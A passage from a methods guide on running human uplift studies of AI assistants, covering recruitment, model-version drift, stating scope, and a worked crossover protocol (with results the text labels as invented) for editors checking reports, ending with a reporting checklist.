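Students can also stand in for some employees. Falessi and colleagues suggest that students resemble programmers at start-ups, which often hire recent graduates, but not engineers in aerospace or car manufacturing, who need knowledge that researchers cannot teach in an afternoon. If a firm wants an assistant for new recruits, final-year students may be better participants than its senior staff.

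Students are also useful for piloting a study, because a lecturer can fix a confusing task and try again with the next class. A company that has lent its staff for one flawed experiment may not lend them again.

### What practitioners told RAND

Paskov and colleagues, whose project was based at RAND, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about human uplift studies. They discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Six were about biology or biological risk. The practitioners were also a convenient sample. Fourteen worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company, so the interviews may not cover problems that arise inside companies or in other countries.

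Researchers often had difficulty recruiting the participants they wanted. One practitioner wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Security researchers often most want to study criminals or other attackers, whom they cannot recruit. Students may know as much as an attacker but not share the attacker's motives or patience.

Professionals are not always so hard to get. Only 4 of 12 turned up at one site for a researcher who worked with Falessi, but Sjøberg and Bergersen, who pay companies for their employees' time and run experiments during working hours, report very few absences. Researchers can also study a phased launch, in which a company gives a tool to some offices before others, so that the participants are the actual users. The comparison is fair if practical limits determine which offices go first, but not if the keenest offices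 go first.

Skill with AI was another concern. One practitioner expected little benefit for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Random assignment balances this skill between the groups on average, but participants may still be more or less skilled than future users. Practitioners suggested recruiting people with a set level of AI skill, training everyone beforehand, or dividing participants by experience and randomising within each level. With enough participants, reporting results by level gives some idea of how the benefit might grow as users learn, which a single average does not.

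### Changing models and baselines

The effect of an assistant is Y(1) − Y(0), and both parts change over time. A newer model changes Y(1), the result with the assistant, and better ordinary software changes Y(0), the result without it. Suppose office workers repeat a study two years later with equally difficult tasks:

| Situation | Time alone | Time with the assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
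| Original study | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Better search engine only | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Better assistant only | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Both | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

In the last row, the saving is the same as in the original study, although people with the assistant now finish in 10 minutes instead of 14. One practitioner called this the "boiling frog" problem. If researchers keep comparing AI with the latest alternative, they may overlook a large rise in people's total capability. In work on dangerous capabilities, that total may matter more than the difference between conditions, so researchers should report the results for each condition as well as the difference.

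A model can also change during a study. One practitioner noticed that an apparently unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If an update reaches all the assisted participants in a between-subjects study at the same point, the comparison stays fair, but the result is an average over two versions.

In a crossover study, a model update between the two parts is harder to spot. The group that starts with the AI uses the old version, and the group that starts unaided uses the new one. If there is no carryover, the usual estimate is the average of the two versions' effects. The groups' totals also differ by the change in the effect, which looks the same as carryover. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the model version for the whole study if the provider allows it. If not, they can record the date and version of every session.

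When a new model comes out, researchers can rerun a benchmark overnight, but repeating a user study requires new participants because the original ones have already seen the tasks. The repeat should also include a new unaided group. Otherwise, researchers would mistake improvements in search engines or in people's own skills for improvements in the assistant.

### Stating the scope

In one of the commentaries published by Feldt and colleagues, Martin Shepperd argues that researchers should define the population they want to draw conclusions about, including tasks and settings as well as people. A study of a thousand randomly chosen accountants would still be weak evidence about accountancy if they all did the same small exercise.

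The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is meant for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but it is also useful for user studies. It covers the exact model version, the safety measures active during testing, and how researchers recruited any human participants. A user study should also report the dates, the tasks, the participants' experience with the work and with AI, and the tools allowed in the unaided condition.

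Between January and April 2022, 206 students at nine US law schools answered questions about three legal complaints. Those who saw highlighting from a Thomson Reuters model took 30% less time on average than those who read the plain text, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

Researchers should state any wider claim in a separate sentence and give a reason for it. Nielsen and colleagues could add that they expect a similar saving among junior lawyers, who do similar fact-finding. They would have much less reason to extend the result to judges, or to a chatbot that answers questions about a complaint without highlighting the text.

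## A worked protocol for a study with 24 participants

Suppose a publisher is considering an AI assistant for its editorial staff, who check short reports against source documents. The publisher can spare 24 people for one session each. The study and its results are invented, but most of the protocol's rules address problems that real studies have had.

### The question and the smallest effect that matters

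The researchers first write down the question: do the publisher's editorial staff judge more statements correctly with the assistant than with only the documents and ordinary search tools? Because the publisher would be paying for access, participants can use the assistant as much or as little as they like, and some may ignore it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 16% of the people with an assistant did not use it for the task.

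Each participant checks two sets of four reports, one set alone and one with the assistant. Every report has ten numbered statements, which participants mark as "supported", "not supported" or "not sure". The primary outcome is the number of correct judgements out of 40 in each set.

The publisher decides that a gain of fewer than 4 correct judgements would not be worth the cost of the licences. That threshold should come from the publisher's costs, not from what a study of 24 people can detect. To check whether the study is large enough, the researchers then assume that scores have a standard deviation of 5 and that each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.25. Under these assumptions, a crossover study with 24 people has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.73 standard deviations, or about 3.7 judgements, and 86% power to detect a gain of 4. If the standard deviation is 6, power for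 a gain of 4 falls to 72%. If a gain of only 2 mattered, the study would need about 76 people.

### Task sets and pilot

The researchers choose eight unpublished documents of similar length from the publisher's archive, because the model may have seen published ones in training and participants might find a finished report online. An editor writes a short report on each document and plants errors, such as a wrong figure or a claim that goes beyond the source. Two other editors independently check the answer key.

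Each set contains 20 errors, but the number per report varies from three to seven. If every report had five, participants could work this out and stop looking after the fifth. They also have to explain each "not supported" answer in a few words, so they can't score by flagging statements at random.

Real reports contain far fewer errors than the ones in the study, so the total score alone could mislead the publisher. An assistant that makes people suspicious of correct statements might do well in the study but waste a lot of time in normal work, so the researchers also count errors caught and correct statements accepted.

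Eight other employees pilot all the reports by hand. The researchers rank the reports by average score, pair those with similar scores, and randomly put one from each pair in set A and the other in set B. Eight people give only a rough idea of difficulty, so the researchers also rotate the sets in the main study.

The pilot should reveal ambiguous statements and show whether the tasks are too easy or too hard. Someone who marks everything "supported" gets 20 out of 40, so an unaided average of about 30 leaves room for scores to rise or fall. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested five programming tasks and, after several pilots, used two of them in their main study. They also tried five versions of their final quiz. Two more employees try the whole session with the assistant to test the timers and logs. The researchers leave all pilot data out of the main results.

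### Training with the assistant

Everyone checks a warm-up report by hand, then practises with the assistant for 15 minutes. Without this practice, completion times would include some time spent learning the interface, such as finding the upload button. All participants practise at the same point in the session, whichever condition comes first.

The practice uses an unrelated document and covers only how to open a file, ask a question and request the page that supports an answer. It does not teach people how to check a report, because those who start by hand could apply that lesson to their unaided work, and some of the assistant's apparent benefit might come from the training. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* also used a simple, unrelated exercise, but only 77% of the people with an assistant completed this online tutorial. In the publisher's study, a researcher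 makes sure everyone finishes the practice.

### Assignment and timetable

Two orders of the conditions and two orders of the task sets give four combinations. Before the session, participants take a ten-statement checking test and say how often they use AI. The researchers rank them by test score and divide the ranking into six blocks of four. A computer then randomly assigns one person from each block to each combination. This puts six people in every combination and prevents the best checkers from ending up in the same one by chance.

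A colleague who does not recruit participants keeps the assignment list, because a recruiter who could see it might steer a keen volunteer towards a particular combination. All four people in a block attend on the same day, so a technical fault or a change to the assistant affects every combination equally.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Rules and questions to check understanding |
| 10–20 | Warm-up report by hand |
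| 20–35 | Practice with the assistant |
| 35–75 | First set |
| 75–80 | Questionnaire |
| 80–95 | Break |
| 95–135 | Second set |
| 135–140 | Questionnaire |
| 140–150 | Final questions |

Each set has a 40-minute limit, which includes time spent waiting for the assistant. If people could work past the limit when they had the assistant, some of their gain might come from the extra minutes. The software moves participants on automatically when time runs out, as it did after 35 minutes in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The pilot should confirm that most people can finish without the assistant in 40 minutes, because a tight limit rewards speed as well as accuracy. If the assistant stops working, the researchers pause the clock and record the interruption.

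### Rules for the manual condition

Participants receive this list in writing, and a researcher reads it aloud:

| Tool | Working alone | Working with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents and their search function | Allowed | Allowed |
| Calculator and dictionary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Web search with AI summaries switched off | Allowed | Allowed |
| The assistant | Not allowed | Allowed |
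| Other chatbots and AI features in any software | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Help from other people | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Without a written list of permitted tools, one participant might avoid all web searches while another asks the AI built into a PDF reader to find a passage. Their unaided scores would then reflect different conditions, and readers could not tell what the researchers had compared the assistant with.

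The list of prohibited tools should describe types of tool as well as name products. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment whose instructions prohibited generative AI "such as ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat, etc." Google has since renamed Bard, and many people now use AI through software they don't think of as a chatbot.

AI search summaries need a separate rule because they appear even when nobody asks for them. A participant working unaided may search for a figure and get an AI-written answer without meaning to, which makes the two conditions more alike and hides part of the assistant's benefit. The researchers turn off or block the summaries on the study laptops and check every morning that they have not come back. They do this in both conditions so that the assistant is the only difference.

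The screen layout should also be the same with and without the assistant. When participants work alone, the assistant's panel remains visible but inactive, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. If the assistant came with a better document viewer, the study could not separate the viewer's benefit from the AI's.

### Detecting forbidden AI use

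Some participants will break the rules, especially if nobody is watching. In the online experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 31% of the people without an assistant left the task page despite a warning. The researchers saved everyone's answers each minute and looked for sudden jumps in length or text copied from a chatbot. They concluded that 13% of this group had probably used AI.

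In a study of 24 people, 13% is about three. If those three each gained 4 correct judgements by secretly using AI during unaided work, a true average gain of 4 would appear as 3.5. The online study's researchers analysed participants by assigned condition, so forbidden AI use probably made their estimate too low.

Participants in the publisher's study mostly tick boxes, so looking for pasted text would reveal little. Instead, the researchers hold the sessions in person, collect phones, block other AI sites and record the screens. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) also describes a trial that required screen recordings to check for unauthorised help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports almost no AI use in the supervised group that had to work without it. However, students who had been allowed AI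 while studying broke more rules on the subsequent test, so researchers should close the assistant completely before anyone starts an unaided set.

At the end, the researchers offer an amnesty, as practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues. They ask, "Did you use any AI tool during the part without the assistant, even by accident? Your answer will not affect your pay, and we will not tell your manager." Participants who fear punishment have a reason to hide rule-breaking. A few may still lie despite the amnesty, so the researchers still need the recordings.

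The main analysis keeps participants who broke the rules in their assigned groups, and a second analysis leaves them out. *Echoes of AI* moved one participant who had used AI without permission into the AI group. One person may not have changed the result much, but moving participants this way lets them choose their own group, which undermines random assignment.

### Model versions and logs

The researchers keep the model version, application, settings and any hidden instructions the same throughout, because otherwise some participants might work with a better assistant than others. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on their benchmark was about 40% higher with one version of the Codex software than with a later one, although the model had the same name. With the later version, the agent ran fewer commands and wrote much less.

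If the provider does not offer fixed versions of the assistant, the researchers can complete all sessions within a few days and send it the same ten test questions each morning. A large change in the answers would suggest an update, although small differences between runs are normal.

The software saves every prompt and reply with the time and the participant's number. It also records when participants open a document or change an answer. If a participant misses an error, researchers can check the logs to see whether the assistant missed it too or the participant ignored its warning. The publisher could choose a better model if the assistant missed the error, or change the training if the participant ignored the warning. Other researchers also need the saved prompts to tell how people used the assistant.

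Each participant has the same ID number on the test, logs and questionnaires, so that the researchers match each person's assisted and unaided scores correctly. Before participants consent, the researchers explain what the software records and who will see the data.

### Questionnaire and grading

After each set, participants complete the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, and estimate how many of the 40 statements they judged correctly. At the end, they say whether the assistant slowed the work down, sped it up or made no difference.

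A computer marks the "supported" answers. For "not supported" answers, two graders who don't know which condition an answer came from decide whether the explanation identifies the planted error. "Not sure" and unanswered statements earn no points, but the researchers count them separately from wrong answers.

### The registered analysis

Before the first session, the researchers register the question, scoring rules, sample size and analysis code. The main analysis estimates the average difference between each person's assisted and unaided scores, adjusted for the order of the conditions and the task set. Completion time and workload are secondary outcomes.

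If someone leaves before finishing both sets, the researchers recruit a replacement and assign them the same combination. They report when each person left and which condition they were in, because replacements can hide that people tend to give up when working alone. They also compare first-set scores for everyone who completed that set, including people who left later.

At the stricter significance threshold of 0.005, a study with 24 people would have 80% power only to detect a gain of about 5 correct judgements or more. The publisher can cancel its licences if the benefit is disappointing, so the researchers register a threshold of 0.05. They will describe a result with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive.

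When a study departs from its plan, readers need to know how. *Confirmation bias* planned to recruit 70 people in one wave and 36 in another. Only 67 completed the first wave, so it recruited 39 for the second. It also changed the payment scheme between waves and added a group without assistance, and disclosed that neither change was in the registered plan.

### When unaided work must come first

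In some studies, participants must work alone before anyone uses the assistant. A teacher may need a first score from students who have had no AI help, or the assistant may teach a method that people will keep using. In that case, all 24 participants complete one task set unaided. The researchers then randomly choose 12 to use the assistant for the other set while the other 12 continue alone. They compare the second scores after adjusting for the first, and they still rotate the task sets. During the break, the assisted group learns to use the assistant while the others practise with ordinary search tools for the same time.

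This design avoids carryover from AI work but is much less precise:

| | Crossover | Everyone starts unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Effect detectable with 80% power | 0.73 standard deviations | 1.16 standard deviations |
| The same effect in correct judgements | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Power to detect a gain of 4 | 86% | 49% |
| Standard error in correct judgements | 1.25 | 1.98 |

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much carryover the researchers expect. If manual work produces no carryover, the crossover's estimate is biased by half the carryover from AI work. Counting both this bias and random error, the two designs are about equally accurate when the carryover from AI work is 0.6 standard deviations, or 3 correct judgements. Above that, the alternative will usually be more accurate.

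Shen and Tamkin found a difference above this level. Programmers who had used GPT-4o while learning a new software library scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on an unaided quiz than those who had learned it without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and about three quarters of the gain remained a week later. Both tests covered material that participants had just studied, so AI use should have a smaller effect on checking an unrelated report.

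The crossover is the better choice because the publisher's staff already know how to check reports. For trainees still learning the skill, starting everyone unaided is safer, but researchers would need nearly 60 people to match the crossover's statistical power.

### Results and conclusion

The table shows the average number of correct judgements out of 40, with six people in each row:

| Order of work | First set | Second set | Change |
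|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, then B with the assistant | 27.5 | 34.5 | +7.0 |
| B alone, then A with the assistant | 28.5 | 33.5 | +5.0 |
| A with the assistant, then B alone | 32.0 | 30.5 | −1.5 |
| B with the assistant, then A alone | 33.0 | 29.5 | −3.5 |

Scores rose by 6.0 on average among people who started alone and fell by 2.5 among those who started with the assistant. The estimated effect of the assistant is half the difference between these two changes, (6.0 + 2.5)/2 = 4.25 correct judgements. If everyone had started alone, the estimate would have been 6.0, which includes 1.75 from the period effect.

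Within the four groups, the individual changes have a standard deviation of 6.0. The standard error is 6.0/√24, or 1.22, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 6.8 (p = 0.002). This is strong evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that the gain reaches the 4 correct judgements the publisher wanted, because the interval includes much smaller gains. The result justifies buying licences for a few months and measuring the benefit again, but not yet signing a long contract.

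The other results help to explain the gain:

| Average per person, unless stated | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Correct statements accepted, out of 20 | 17.5 | 17.75 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 30 | 37 |
| Workload | 62 | 47 |
| Median time | 34 minutes | 29 minutes |
| People who ran out of time | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

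Almost all of the improvement came from catching more errors. Participants thought they had gained 7 correct judgements, but they had gained 4.25. They still missed more than a fifth of the errors with the assistant, so the publisher should not treat staff's greater confidence as a reason to drop its second check.

Filled in for this study, and with an invented name for the assistant, the reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines* might read:

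Twenty-four editorial staff at one publisher checked short reports in a single session. Access to Assistant M (version 2.1) raised the number of correct judgements by an estimated 4.25 out of 40 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.8), compared with using the same documents and ordinary search tools without generative AI. Extending this result to other staff, longer reports or newer models would require further evidence.

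### A reporting checklist

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 recommendations. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves research, but most of the items below give readers information they need to judge or repeat a study:

- The study design, participants, assistant and comparison, stated in the title or abstract.
- How participants were recruited, their experience with the task and with AI, and how many enrolled, finished and entered the analysis.
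- The tools allowed in each condition, and any other difference between the conditions.
- The model and software versions, settings, hidden instructions and dates of use.
- How the researchers assigned people to conditions, and who could see the assignments in advance.
- How many people used the assistant when they had it, and how many used AI when they should not have.
- The primary outcome, the smallest effect that matters, the scoring rules and the agreement between graders.
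- The mean and standard deviation in each condition, and the effect in its original units with a confidence interval and exact p-value.
- A link to the registered plan, with every departure from it.
- Any harm, such as overconfidence or weaker unaided work, measured in the same way in both conditions.
- Funding, conflicts of interest and any free access from an AI company.
- Where to find the tasks, prompts, anonymised data and analysis code.
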